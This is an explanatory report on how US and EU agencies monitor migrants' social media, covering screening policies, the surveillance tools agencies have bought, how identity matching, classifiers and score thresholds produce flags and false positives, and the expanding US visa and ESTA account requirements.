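# Monitoring migrants through social media: government surveillance and civil liberties

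## What does it mean to monitor migrants through social media?

Monitoring migrants through social media means that governments collect and analyze what noncitizens post online and the accounts they use. Noncitizens include tourists, asylum seekers and long-term permanent residents. Sometimes an officer types a name into a search engine and reads what comes up, but software does a growing share of the work, gathering posts in bulk and selecting a few for a person to read. Officials use this information to decide applications, find people they may deport, and learn where groups of people are heading.

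### Three purposes

Screening means checking a person's social media accounts when they apply for a visa, a travel permit or an immigration status. For example, the US State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) lists students among the many groups of visa applicants whose online presence the department already reviews.

Enforcement focuses on people who are already in the country. In 2012 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, filled in a form for its parent department explaining how it meant to use the internet. The form, DHS (2012), describes searches that help officers locate and arrest people who may be deportable, and help the agency's lawyers prepare cases against them. ICE already had government and commercial databases for this, but it argued that social media held information they lacked.

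Monitoring used to follow or forecast migration tracks groups rather than particular people. From about 2017, staff at the European Union's asylum agency read posts in languages that refugees use and sent EU governments reports on routes and smugglers' offers. The EU's data-protection regulator halted the work in 2019. Such reports don't need to name anyone, but the staff who compile them will still see many people's names.

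Information collected for one of these purposes can be used for another. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York that opposes much of this monitoring, describes an example in *Social Media Monitoring*. The State Department stores the account names that people give on US visa forms in a consular database. A targeting system at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which carries out deportations, then copies that database, and DHS personnel can consult the names there.

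### The agencies

Eight bodies come up again and again in this subject.

- The US State Department runs embassies and consulates, where its officers grant or refuse visas.
- DHS is the US department responsible for borders and immigration, and it works mainly through the three branches that follow.
- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects travellers at the border and runs ESTA, the online permit for short visits without a visa.
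- ICE finds, detains and deports people inside the country.
- US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for permanent residence, citizenship and other benefits.
- The European Asylum Support Office (EASO), which became the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) in 2022, helps member states run their asylum systems.
- Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, helps member states police the Union's outer borders and studies the routes people take across them.
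- The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the independent authority that polices how EU institutions and agencies, including EUAA and Frontex, use personal data.

### The people watched

Visa applicants make up the largest group. According to the Brennan Center, the State Department planned to collect social media account names from about 15 million travellers a year through its visa forms. Earlier, at least two DHS pilot programmes targeted Syrian refugees, and at least two used an analytical tool that catered to Arabic speakers.

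Monitoring can extend to people whose immigration status is secure. In 2017 DHS revised a public notice about its immigration records to cover social-media handles and search results. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, points out in *Social Media Monitoring* (2018) that the change applied to permanent residents and naturalised citizens.

Monitoring also reaches other citizens through the people they know. An officer who reads an applicant's page also reads the comments that a cousin in Ohio left on it. The Brennan Center notes that programmes aimed at foreigners gather information about American relatives, friends and business associates, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because they collect so broadly. Citizens can also appear on the forms. In comments on a USCIS plan to ask for account names, the Brennan Center (2025) objected that many of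 the people affected would be citizens or permanent residents.

ICE's most recent plans reach further, to anyone who writes about the agency. Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025) described a request for information in which ICE asked contractors about a round-the-clock monitoring programme. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, summarised an investigation by the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at Berkeley, who had seen documents about real-time monitoring and daily reports on "negative references to ICE". Wilkins's article describes a plan and a search for contractors, which is weaker evidence than the deployment claimed in its headline, because an agency can ask for a service and never buy it, or buy it and find that it does less than the vendor promised.

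Migrants are easier to watch than most people because they rely so heavily on social media. Someone planning a journey asks in a Facebook group which crossing is open and what a smuggler charges. After arrival, the same person may find a room and a job through contacts online, and talk to parents by video because there is no other way to see them. Logging off would protect their privacy, but they would lose this help and contact. Their posts also accumulate for years before any official reads them, and were often written in another language for people who understood the jokes.

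Migrants also have more to lose, because officials have wide discretion over their status. The State Department calls a visa a privilege that the government may withhold, and treats every visa decision as a national security decision. It says it uses all available information to find inadmissible applicants, including those who threaten public safety. A consular officer who doubts an applicant's intentions can refuse a visa without proving a crime, so a lawful post can count against the applicant in a way it could not in a criminal court.

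Officials can also use their discretion in a migrant's favour. ICE's 2012 form included searches for facts that might persuade the agency not to pursue a case, such as pregnancy, serious illness, military service or being a child's main carer. ICE also wanted such facts when it set the conditions for releasing someone from custody. The form doesn't show how often officers looked for reasons to be lenient.

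### The basic terms

Anyone can read a public post, but only people approved by its author can read a private one. In 2012 ICE committed to reading only public posts and respecting privacy settings unless it had legal authority to go further. The State Department gets around this distinction by instructing visa applicants to set their profiles to "public", so officers can read posts that were previously private.

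Open-source intelligence is information gathered from publicly available material, such as public social media posts and news reports. A DHS summary reposted in *New Privacy Impact Assessment from Homeland Security* (pogowasright.org, 2019) uses the term for CBP's monitoring of public social media. CBP justified the monitoring by the need to protect its staff and buildings from violence and natural disasters.

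A social-media identifier is the username or handle for a person's account, not its password. John Kelly, then Secretary of Homeland Security, told a House hearing in February 2017 that visitors might have to hand over passwords, as EPIC recounts, but the forms that followed asked for handles. An identifier makes it easier to match identities, which means deciding that an account and an official record belong to the same person. Without one, an officer looking for a man with a common name may have hundreds of candidates.

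After an agency collects posts, it has to pick out the ones worth reading. The crudest method is a list of keywords. Records that EPIC obtained from DHS showed that words such as "subway", "drug" and "virus" triggered monitoring, so a complaint about a late train might have been enough. Another method is a classifier, which is software that sorts text or images into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". A flag is a mark that the software or an analyst puts on a person or post for closer review. It becomes a lead if an analyst passes the information to officers as a reason to investigate or locate someone. Most flags need never become leads, and the value of the monitoring depends a good deal on who checks the flags before they do.

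A false positive is a harmless person or post that the process has wrongly flagged. People can make this mistake without a classifier. The Brennan Center describes a 2012 case in which DHS agents at Los Angeles airport refused entry to a British traveller who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", by which he meant that he was going to party.

### The 2012 rules

DHS wrote its rules for social media monitoring after an embarrassing disclosure. In 2011 EPIC sued for records of the department's monitoring and obtained nearly 300 pages. They showed that DHS had paid the defence contractor General Dynamics to watch public posts for threats, and that the monitoring also covered criticism of DHS and debate about its policies. A House subcommittee questioned officials in February 2012, and members of both parties were unhappy with the answers.

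DHS's *Privacy Policy for Operational Use of Social Media* (2012) followed in June. "Operational use" means collecting personal information from social media to investigate someone, decide on a benefit, or do anything else that could affect a person's rights or privileges. Each branch had to establish that its use was lawful and follow the department's privacy rules. But DHS exempted intelligence work and "situational awareness" by its National Operations Center, the general watch for events and threats. A commentary in beSpacific's *DHS Privacy Policy for Operational Use of Social Media* noted that the second exemption covered the activity the hearings had been about.

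Congress had not legislated specifically on how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses social media. In undated training slides, the department acknowledges that no law explicitly authorises this use, and treats the power as a natural extension of each branch's existing mission.

Branches put the policy into practice by filling in a standard form for each kind of use. The department's template set out eight rules of behaviour, and ICE answered "no" to four of them on its form for immigration enforcement.

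| Rule in the DHS template | ICE's answer | ICE's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use only government equipment | No | Officers in fast-moving situations may have no suitable government device |
| Use accounts that show a DHS affiliation | No | Disclosure could endanger officers, warn the people they seek or reveal legal strategy |
| Read posts without interacting with their authors | Yes | |
| Respect privacy settings | Yes | Officers need legal authority to enter restricted spaces |
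| Collect the minimum personal information | No | The record systems have an exemption from this part of the Privacy Act |
| Safeguard personal information | Yes | |
| Record the date, the site, the information and its use | No | Staff keep what they would have kept on paper |
| Complete annual privacy training | Yes | Staff will do so once the training is available |

The DHS Privacy Office approved the form on 6 November 2012. Undercover work had a separate form, so the promise not to interact with posters did not cover it. Of the four refusals, the one about record-keeping probably matters most for judging the practice now. If officers do not log which sites they visited and what they did with the results, nobody can later work out how often the searches helped or misled them.

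ICE gave the same answer about record-keeping on a second form, for general research, also catalogued as DHS (2012). The form covered looking up suspected hackers, people due to meet ICE officials, and the judges and opposing lawyers in ICE's cases. CBP also used the department's template, in DHS (2015).

### From pilots to routine collection

In 2016 DHS tested social-media screening in five pilot programmes at USCIS and one at ICE. USCIS's own evaluations were discouraging, but the government continued with the policy. In June 2017 the State Department began asking some visa applicants for the social-media handles they had used over the previous five years. EPIC notes that the department called the questions voluntary but warned that refusing to answer could delay or prevent a visa. ICE also wanted software that could predict which foreigners would contribute to society and which might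 commit terrorism, but gave up on it in 2018.

In March 2018, the State Department proposed asking nearly all visa applicants for their social media handles. The White House budget office, which must approve the forms that federal agencies give the public, agreed in April 2019. Two years later, it rejected a DHS request to collect social media identifiers on immigration forms because the request did not meet the requirements of the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law governing such forms.

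The expansion since January 2025 is based largely on Executive Order 14161, which President Trump issued that month to tighten the vetting of foreigners. USCIS revived the rejected request in March 2025. DHS said the collection was necessary to comply with the order, and in October the Brennan Center (2025) complained that the department was giving even less detail about its reasons than before.

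The State Department expanded its own reviews in stages. In June 2025 it announced that students and exchange visitors would have to make their profiles public, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *DOS Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2025). The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting* (2025) extended the requirement to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their dependents from 15 December. On 30 March 2026 the State Department (2026) added fiancés, religious workers and holders of visas for crime and trafficking victims, among others. On 1 October it added foreign journalists, along with Canadian and Mexican professionals who work in the United States under the North American trade agreement.

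Visitors who travel to the United States without a visa can still choose whether to answer the social media question on the ESTA form. CBP announced in December 2025 that it would make the question compulsory. It had announced a similar plan in 2021, but the question was still optional after the budget office's review. When Van der Velde checked on 3 December 2026, CBP had not yet published the second of the two notices it needs to make the change (*The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*, 2026).

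## How do the tools turn public posts into flags and leads?

A social media handle on a visa form gives an agency one account to look at. Before an officer sees a warning, someone has to collect the posts, decide whose they are, pick out the few that seem to matter and rank them. Some systems start with a named person and search for posts, while others start with a word or a place and search for people.

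The fullest public record is on Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST), a web-based search tool that ICE began using in 2014. ICE explained how GOST worked in DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023), a form ICE completed in 2019 for the department's privacy office. The contract for the tool is in ICE's *Exhibit B* (2021), a set of records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

There is much less evidence about the newer products, and what it shows depends on its source. An agency's account of its own searches documents use, a contract term shows what the agency asked for, and a vendor's description shows what the company hoped to sell. For several products, there is little evidence beyond the vendor's description.

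### Collecting the posts

An officer can open the account that an applicant named on a form. Scraping programs automate this by loading public pages and copying the text, pictures and dates. Some platforms also license data feeds, which deliver new posts in bulk, and data brokers sell files compiled from many sources. Each collected post has a handle and a time, and sometimes a place.

GOST combined several of these methods. ICE uploaded a file with 30 to 50 facts about each person, such as addresses, phone numbers, handles and course of study. The software then searched the open web, paid sources such as LexisNexis and TransUnion, and pages that Giant Oak had saved earlier, expecting them to drop out of search engines. ICE may therefore have been able to find posts that had since been taken down. Giant Oak kept its full list of paid sources secret, even from ICE.

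Beyond social media, the 2017 contract required Giant Oak to report changes in people's credit, utility, insurance and employment records, but it excluded number-plate databases. ICE may want more of this kind of data. In January 2026 it asked advertising-technology and data companies how they could support investigations, though only in a request for information, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*.

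Zignal Labs, whose software ICE licensed in 2025, advertises that it analyses far more posts. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* quotes a company pamphlet that gives a figure of more than eight billion a day. That is the vendor's own figure for everything its system processes, and ICE staff will see only a tiny part of it.

Accounts differ on whether the government collects only what anyone can see. ICE told the privacy office that GOST did not log in to any account or get around privacy settings, and the contract barred Giant Oak's staff from contacting the people they searched for or impersonating anyone. But Gibbons-Shapiro (2026) writes in *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* that ICE uses another company, PenLink, to scrape information and creates fake accounts to track people. Common Dreams relays a report by the journalist Ken Klippenstein,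 based on leaked documents, that DHS staff assume false identities online under a programme called "masked engagement". These accounts could all be right, since the rules for one contractor do not necessarily apply to the agency's own officers or to another supplier.

Collection also strips posts of context, which later steps can't restore. A scraper may copy a sarcastic reply without the message it answered, or store a repost as if the person had written it.

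### Deciding whose account it is

One standard method of identity matching starts with the odds that a randomly chosen account is the right one and adjusts them for each detail that agrees with the official record:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the person is the same ÷ chance of agreement if the person is different)

Suppose there are a million possible accounts, so the odds that any one of them matches the record start at about one to a million. The record and one account both give Chicago. If 90% of true pairs agree on the city and 1% of unrelated pairs do, the shared city multiplies the odds by 90, but a match is still very unlikely. A shared phone number is far stronger evidence. If half of true pairs share a number, compared with one in a million unrelated pairs, it multiplies the odds by 500,000. Together, the two clues bring the odds to 45 to one in favour of a match.

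The calculation is valid only if the clues are independent, and in families they often aren't. Two brothers may share a surname, a city and a phone contract, so the software can identify the wrong brother with very high confidence.

Names written in other alphabets are harder to match. One Arabic name can appear as Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed in different records, and many unrelated people have it. The GOST contract provided for a social scientist to improve name matching for particular ethnic groups and languages. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Database for Finding ‘Derogatory’ Online Speech* describes a slide about refining how the system handles Arabic names. Julie Mao, of the legal group Just Futures Law, told the outlet that the records raised concern about discriminatory targeting of Arab communities. The slide is compatible with such targeting, but better name matching would also keep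 some people from being confused with a namesake. Whether the targeting was discriminatory depends on whom ICE chose to search for.

ICE used Social Security numbers to make its matches more certain. CBP explained in another DHS *Privacy Threshold Analysis* that it could obtain these numbers through Babel X, Babel Street's search platform. CBP staff mostly looked up phone numbers, email addresses and usernames, and a phone number search sometimes returned a name, a home address and a Social Security number.

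ShadowDragon, a company that has sold to ICE, markets a tool called SocialNet. The company says an investigator can enter a name, handle or email address and get back the accounts and connections linked to it.

If a post is attributed to the wrong person at this point, every later result that relies on that match will be unreliable, even if the software translates and classifies the post correctly.

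### Sorting what people wrote

In CBP's pilot of Babel X, users could build "hotlists" of keywords related to an event or to people they considered dangerous, and review the posts that matched. They could type a term in English and search more than 52 social media platforms in more than 200 languages.

ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates employee misconduct and protects staff, used GOST in a similar way. The office supplied the names of employees under threat and words that might imply violence against ICE. Each day it received screenshots of matching posts, and its staff passed on any threat they found credible.

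Keyword searches flag song lyrics, news reports and posts that quote a threat to condemn it, and they miss anyone who avoids the listed words. Translated keywords can have unrelated meanings. The Spanish word for "bomb", *bomba*, also means a pump and a Puerto Rican style of music and dance.

A classifier uses more of the wording. Its developers give it posts that people have labeled by hand, for example as threats or harmless, and it learns which patterns go with each label. It then scores each new post in every category, perhaps 0.82 for "threat". The score reflects how closely the post resembles the threats in the training examples. It doesn't necessarily mean the post has an 82% chance of being a threat, because the true chance depends on how common threats are among the posts the agency is checking.

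Other classifiers sort posts by topic or sentiment (whether the writer sounds positive or negative). Fivecast, an Australian company that sells a tool called ONYX to CBP, also markets emotion detection. 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’* describes company charts that plot a person's anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time.

According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), ICE asked for something similar in a May 2025 work statement for monitoring criticism of the agency. A contractor would label each post about ICE by tone, from positive to negative, and track how individual users' emotions changed over weeks or months. In another document, quoted by Townhall, ICE asked for analysis of whether people making threats had a "proclivity for violence".

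Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told 404 Media that such emotion-reading tools are "junk science." That may be too sweeping, since software can often tell an angry post from a cheerful one, but anger is weak evidence of danger. A man whose brother ICE has just detained will probably sound furious, as will thousands of others who never hurt anyone.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can translate a whole thread, explain slang and write a summary for an analyst. ICE has documented a similar use in *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's inventory of its AI systems. Models summarise tips that the public submits online, so that staff can grasp each one before reading it in full. FedScoop reports that these are commercial models not trained on agency data. The tips are not themselves social media posts, although a tip may well quote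 one.

A good language model will handle dialect and sarcasm much better than a word list. But a six-word post may not contain enough information to determine its meaning, and the model will usually produce a fluent English translation anyway. An analyst who can't read the original can't easily tell that another translation was possible.

### Pictures, places and contacts

Image recognition works much like a text classifier, but it is trained on labelled pictures instead of labelled sentences. A Fivecast employee said in a talk that a colleague had spent "a huge amount of time" teaching the system to recognise the painkiller OxyContin from photographs of pills. The labels such software assigns can be wrong. CBP acknowledges this in DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, the inventory entry for NexisXplore, which CBP uses to translate text and recognise objects in pictures.

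Face-matching software converts the face in each of two images into a long list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. If the similarity exceeds a set level, the software reports a match.

Face matching produces more false matches as the number of pictures searched grows. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, checking a face against 50 pictures will almost never produce a false match, but checking it against ten million will produce about 100. ICE kept the number of comparisons small with GOST by limiting its face matching to pictures the tool had already found while searching for the same person. ICE has since bought PenLink's Tangles, whose face matching is less clearly limited. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026), Tangles detects faces in an image and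 attempts to identify them. It can also analyse the sentiment of posts and put accounts on a watch list.

When ICE's counterterrorism unit looked for people who had overstayed their visas, it mainly wanted GOST to provide their locations. Some posts carry a geotag, the coordinates that a phone attaches to them. Babel X users could draw a boundary on a map, called a geofence, and see public posts from inside it, but only those from people who had left location sharing on. Without a geotag, an analyst has to infer a location from clues such as a shop sign, an employer's name or a friend's comment. These clues go out of date, and a photograph taken at a cousin's flat may lead officers there instead of to the person they are looking for.

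PenLink's other product, Webloc, uses phone-location data rather than posts to show which phones were in an area at a given time and where else they went. Palantir, a data-analysis company, sells ICE an app called ELITE that scores addresses. Gibbons-Shapiro says the score measures how recent and accurate the address information is likely to be.

The tools can also help locate a person through their contacts. GOST drew a "social graph", a map of a person's family and known associates. Under the contract, the first search covered information directly connected to the target, including any associates who turned up in it. If that search didn't locate the target, ICE could ask for a second search of public information about family members, friends or co-workers. ICE acknowledged that the associates might be US citizens. The map can exaggerate how close people are, because following someone online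 may mean friendship, a business interest or a click made years ago and forgotten.

### Scores and thresholds

The software can then combine these signals into one number. GOST ranked its results from 0 to 100 by their relevance to the user's task, so a high score marked a result to read first and did not measure how likely the person was to be dangerous.

A score becomes a flag when it reaches a set threshold. If an agency sets the threshold at 80, an analyst reviews everyone who scores 80 or more. The figures below are invented and describe 100,000 monitored people, of whom 100 pose a real concern.

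| Threshold | People of concern flagged | People of concern missed | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 10 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 80 | 70 | 30 | 1,998 | 3.4% |
| 95 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 23% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 finds 20 more people of concern but also flags almost 8,000 more harmless people. Raising it to 95 avoids flagging nearly all harmless people but misses most people of concern. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a score that better distinguishes the two groups. Even at 95, most flags in this example are wrong because harmless people far outnumber people of concern.

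The example is about the same scale as ICE's plans. The GOST contract allowed up to 1.2 million searches and continuous monitoring of up to 120,000 people or organisations, with alerts no more than once a day. ICE staff could set "threshold alerts" for people they weren't actively investigating.

To choose a threshold sensibly, an agency needs to know how many mistakes the software makes at each setting. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16% of the AI uses that DHS had contracted out came with information about the models' performance. The GOST contract provided for a data scientist to test the accuracy of its algorithms, but that provision doesn't show how accurate they are.

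GOST also used the results that analysts selected as valuable to rank later searches. This should help if the analysts choose well. But if they keep selecting angry political posts that produce no useful leads, the software will rank more of these posts at the top, and the analysts may conclude that such posts are widespread.

### The analyst's check

According to ICE, a GOST alert went to analysts before it could reach an arrest team. The analysts first decided whether the material concerned the right person and had any value. They then checked government databases again and searched by hand before entering anything in LeadTrac, the system where ICE kept its leads. 404 Media, citing the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, reports that in a related programme for visa applicants, software returned a red or green result, which an ICE officer reviewed before passing it to the consular officer who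 made the decision.

CBP likewise reported that it did not act solely on what Babel X found. But when staff linked a finding to a traveller, they saved it in CBP's own systems for 75 years, so an analyst's hasty judgement about a student could still be on file when the student retires.

Even with human review, a flag can be the main reason for stopping someone. CBP says that the output of NexisXplore is never the sole basis for a decision, but DHS classifies CBP's use of the tool as "high-impact" AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the official definition, which covers systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The tool went into operation on 1 January 2025, yet in the 2025 inventory DHS still listed its pre-deployment testing and operator training as in progress.

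A Just Security article makes a related objection about a different CBP system, which DHS had classed as not affecting rights because an agent reviews its output. It argues that the tool starts the events that lead to someone's detention. The objection has merit, since the reviewer can reject a false flag but will never see the people the software passed over. However, a reviewer who has time, reads the language and opens the original page can prevent a good deal of harm.

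### One post from collection to an officer's screen

Ahmad Khalil, a fictional student from Jordan, holds a US student visa. In 2016, shelling in Syria killed his cousin, and Ahmad posted a photograph of the funeral on Facebook with a caption in Arabic: "My cousin the *shahid*. We will not forget you." Arabic speakers use *shahid* for people killed in war, and often for victims of accidents and disasters too. The usual English translation is "martyr", which may suggest a militant to an American reader. In the photograph, mourners carry a black banner with the Shahada, the Muslim declaration of faith. Those words appear on the flags of Saudi Arabia and some armed groups.

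Ahmad stopped using Facebook years ago and forgot to list his account on his visa form. A data broker's file connects the account to his phone number. The scraper copies the photograph and caption but not the forty comments offering condolences. The software correctly attributes the account to Ahmad because the phone number, surname and home town match his visa record.

The software then translates the caption as "My cousin the martyr. We will not forget you." A classifier was trained on examples in which "martyr" usually appeared beside praise for attacks, so it adds 40 points to Ahmad's score. The image software finds that the banner resembles an armed group's flag and adds 30. Another mourner in the photograph is one of Ahmad's Facebook friends and is already on a watch list, which adds 10. The total is 80 and the threshold is 75, so the software flags him.

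If the translation had been "my late cousin", the caption might have added 5 points instead of 40, bringing the total to 45, and no analyst would have seen the post. A threshold of 85 would also have kept the post from analysts, even with the original translation.

The analyst's screen shows Ahmad's name, his face, the number 80, the English caption and a red box around the banner. An analyst who reads Arabic opens the page, sees the condolences and dismisses the flag in a minute. A colleague who relies on the translation sees what look like three separate warning signs, although all come from one funeral. He writes "praises martyr, extremist flag, known associate" and sends it as a lead to an officer, who reads only that line.

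ICE knew about this kind of mistake. The lawsuit records include training slides on the Shahada and on distinguishing "derogatory" uses of Islamic or Arab culture from legitimate ones. They also refer to a guide to the symbols of 115 organisations and include a warning to research anything analysts can't identify. The same slides list "Using Google to Translate Arabic to English" as a topic, so ICE evidently expected some analysts to work without being able to read Arabic.

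### What the agencies have bought

ICE and CBP have bought several products with overlapping functions. The most recent is from Hootsuite, best known for software that businesses use to schedule and track their own posts. In *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions*, Kimery (2026) reported in October that ICE's contract covers AI-powered monitoring, visual recognition and the analysis of historical data. A press office could use all of these to follow its publicity, so the contract alone doesn't show that ICE uses Hootsuite to look for migrants.

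| Product | Buyer | Reported spending | Best evidence of what it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOST | ICE | More than $10 million from 2017; a contract ended in August 2022 | Documented use | 404 Media |
| Babel X | CBP | Not stated | Documented use in a pilot | DHS |
| NexisXplore | CBP | Not stated | Documented use | DHS |
| Fivecast ONYX | CBP | About $3.4 million, 2019–2022 | Contract terms and vendor description | 404 Media |
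| Zignal Labs | ICE | $5.7 million over five years | Vendor description | Jacobin |
| Tangles and Webloc | ICE | $2 million in September 2025 | Press description of functions | Immigration Policy Tracking Project |
| Monitoring by Amivero | ICE | Up to $8.19 million over three years | Contract terms | YAC News |
| Hootsuite | ICE | Not stated | Contract terms | Kimery |

In September 2025, four months after drafting the work statement on posts about the agency, ICE hired Amivero, a Virginia firm, to watch for threats. The order answers part of the doubt about the plan that Wilkins described, because it shows that ICE did buy a monitoring service. It does not show whether Amivero provides the emotion tracking or how well that tracking works.

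Babel X has moved beyond its pilot. Immigration Impact reports that DHS's inventory lists Babel as a tool for collecting and analysing posts related to specific travellers, to supplement manual review. DHS asked for more time to make Babel and ONYX comply with federal AI safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis*.

CBP has given conflicting accounts of whether ONYX is meant for vetting. In a statement of work from May 2023, which it later put on its website, the agency wrote that the tool would enhance its "tactical targeting, analysis and vetting capabilities". A similar document lists vetting among the purposes of Dataminr, a product that watches for breaking events. But when 404 Media asked about both tools in April 2025 for *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*, CBP replied, without elaborating, that it used neither "for vetting or travel application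 processing". CBP may have changed its plans after 2023, or it may have used "vetting" in a narrower sense in its reply. The documents show what CBP wanted when it wrote them, but they can't establish that its officers used ONYX to decide travel applications.

The argument over Zignal is about whom ICE watches. Neowin's *ICE now using AI software* reports that the licences went to Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative branch. Critics expect ICE to use them against immigrant families and activists. The Blaze's *No, ICE isn’t terrorizing innocent families with social media surveillance* replies that ICE is looking for people who are in the country illegally and have broken the law, that anyone with an active visa has nothing to fear, and that public posts are fair evidence. The last point is serious because police have always been free to read what people publish. The claim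 about visa holders is harder to accept, because ICE's own form for GOST shows that it monitored students with valid visas to see, among other things, whether they had switched to a field of study with military uses.

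## How does the United States screen the accounts of visa and immigration applicants?

Most foreign students give the US government their social media account names before they arrive, because the visa form asks for them. If they later apply to stay, a different agency may ask again. The State Department, CBP and USCIS each do their own screening, and they differ in whether an applicant has to answer and how much of an account an officer can see.

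| | Visa | Travel without a visa (ESTA) | Permanent residence, asylum, citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State Department | CBP | USCIS |
| Account names | Compulsory since 2019 | Optional; CBP proposes to make them compulsory | Nine forms may ask, under an approval of February 2026 |
| Private profiles | Applicants for many visas must make them public | No such instruction so far | Officers respect privacy settings |
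| What can follow | Delay or refusal | Refusal, after which the traveller needs a visa | Questions, then possibly refusal |

### Executive Order 14161

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14161, which instructs the Secretary of Homeland Security to ensure that all foreigners seeking admission, or already in the country, "are vetted and screened to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Milliken, 2026, *Policy primer*). The State Department and USCIS have since tightened their screening, and CBP has proposed to do the same.

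When the White House budget office rejected the USCIS form questions in 2021, it told DHS to prove that the answers were useful enough to outweigh the costs, according to Emile Ayoub, a Brennan Center lawyer whom Malleck (2026) interviewed in *Q&A*. Under the order to screen as much as possible, an agency instead has to explain why it would leave out a source of information.

In September 2026, the State Department wrote, "Every visa adjudication is fundamentally a national security decision." It called a visa "a privilege granted at the government's discretion, not an entitlement". On this view, officers should look at everything they can find, because nobody has a claim to a visa and a mistaken approval can put Americans in danger. A spokesperson quoted by Lewis (2026), in *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*, also gave fraud prevention as a reason.

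USCIS makes a more practical argument in its *Supporting Statement for Generic Clearance for the Collection of Social Media Identifier(s)* (2025). The agency says its officers already read public posts in some cases and spend a lot of time confirming that an account belongs to the applicant. If applicants name their own accounts, officers save that time and are less likely to hold a stranger's posts against them. The agency adds that posts can help an applicant, for instance by confirming a job or a past journey.

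The point about strangers' posts is a good one, since software easily confuses brothers and namesakes, but it doesn't show that officers need to read the accounts at all. When members of the public asked for evidence of that need, USCIS replied in its *30-Day Public Comment Response Matrix* (2025) that criminals and terrorists had revealed their intentions on social media, but it cited no cases or figures.

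### Visas

In the version of its 2018 proposal for people immigrating permanently, the State Department asked for five years of social media identifiers, phone numbers, email addresses and foreign travel, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS requests comment on a revision of a currently existing information collection*. The department announced the collection of identifiers on 31 May 2019.

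For the next six years, applicants could keep the accounts they named private, and consular officers saw only what was public. In 2025, the department instructed student applicants to make their profiles public, and it has since extended that instruction three times.

| In force from | Applicants who must make their profiles public |
|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | Students (F and M visas), exchange visitors (J) and their dependants |
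| 15 December 2025 | Skilled workers (H-1B) and their dependants (H-4) |
| 30 March 2026 | Fiancés (K), religious workers (R), trainees (H-3), cultural exchange participants (Q), diplomats' household staff (A-3, G-5), informants (S), victims of trafficking and other crimes (T, U) |
| 1 October 2026 | Foreign journalists (I), Canadian and Mexican professionals (TN) and their dependants (TD) |

The instruction to make social media accounts public does not cover ordinary tourist and business visas or visas for permanent immigrants, although the State Department writes that it applies the same rigorous standard to all visa applicants. A tourist from Brazil has to name her Instagram account but may keep it private, while a Brazilian student has to make hers public.

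An applicant who makes a profile public opens it to everyone, not just the consulate. This matters most for T and U visa applicants, since a trafficker or a violent former partner may be looking for them. A foreign correspondent who makes a private account public may expose friends and contacts who never expected strangers to see them there. The department did not say in its announcement when applicants could make their profiles private again.

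Many applicants first experienced the change as a delay. When the H-1B extension began, the law firm Taft told clients in *DOS Expands Mandatory Social Media and Online Presence Review* to expect consulates to cancel or move their appointments. In *Federal*, a note for the law firm DLA Piper, Boyle (2025) also warned of longer processing.

Applicants have much less information about which posts could lead to a visa denial. IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) pointed out that the department's latest announcement left out how officers would evaluate what they found. Journalists had even less information at first. Lewis reported in August that the news had come out through a leaked memo in the *Daily Signal*, a conservative outlet. The White House shared the article on X, but the State Department would not confirm the details until September.

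### Travel without a visa

Citizens of 42 countries, including Australia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, can visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa if CBP approves their ESTA application. According to Milliken, the permit costs $40, takes at most three days and sometimes only minutes to get, and normally lasts two years.

The ESTA form for visa-free visitors includes a social media question that travellers may still leave blank. On 10 December 2025, CBP gave notice that it "is adding social media as a mandatory data element" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US Plans Mandatory Social Media Check for Visa-Free Visitors*, 2025). The answer would cover the previous five years. Travellers would probably have to provide identifiers, as on the visa form, which is how VisasNews' *ESTA, social media, visas* (2026) reads the notice. Critics often describe the requirement as five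 years of social media "history", which sounds like a demand for the posts themselves.

CBP also planned to collect other information "when feasible". Van der Velde lists phone numbers from the past five years, email addresses from the past ten, details of family members, and biometrics that could include DNA. CBP would also stop taking new applications through its website and accept them only through a phone app.

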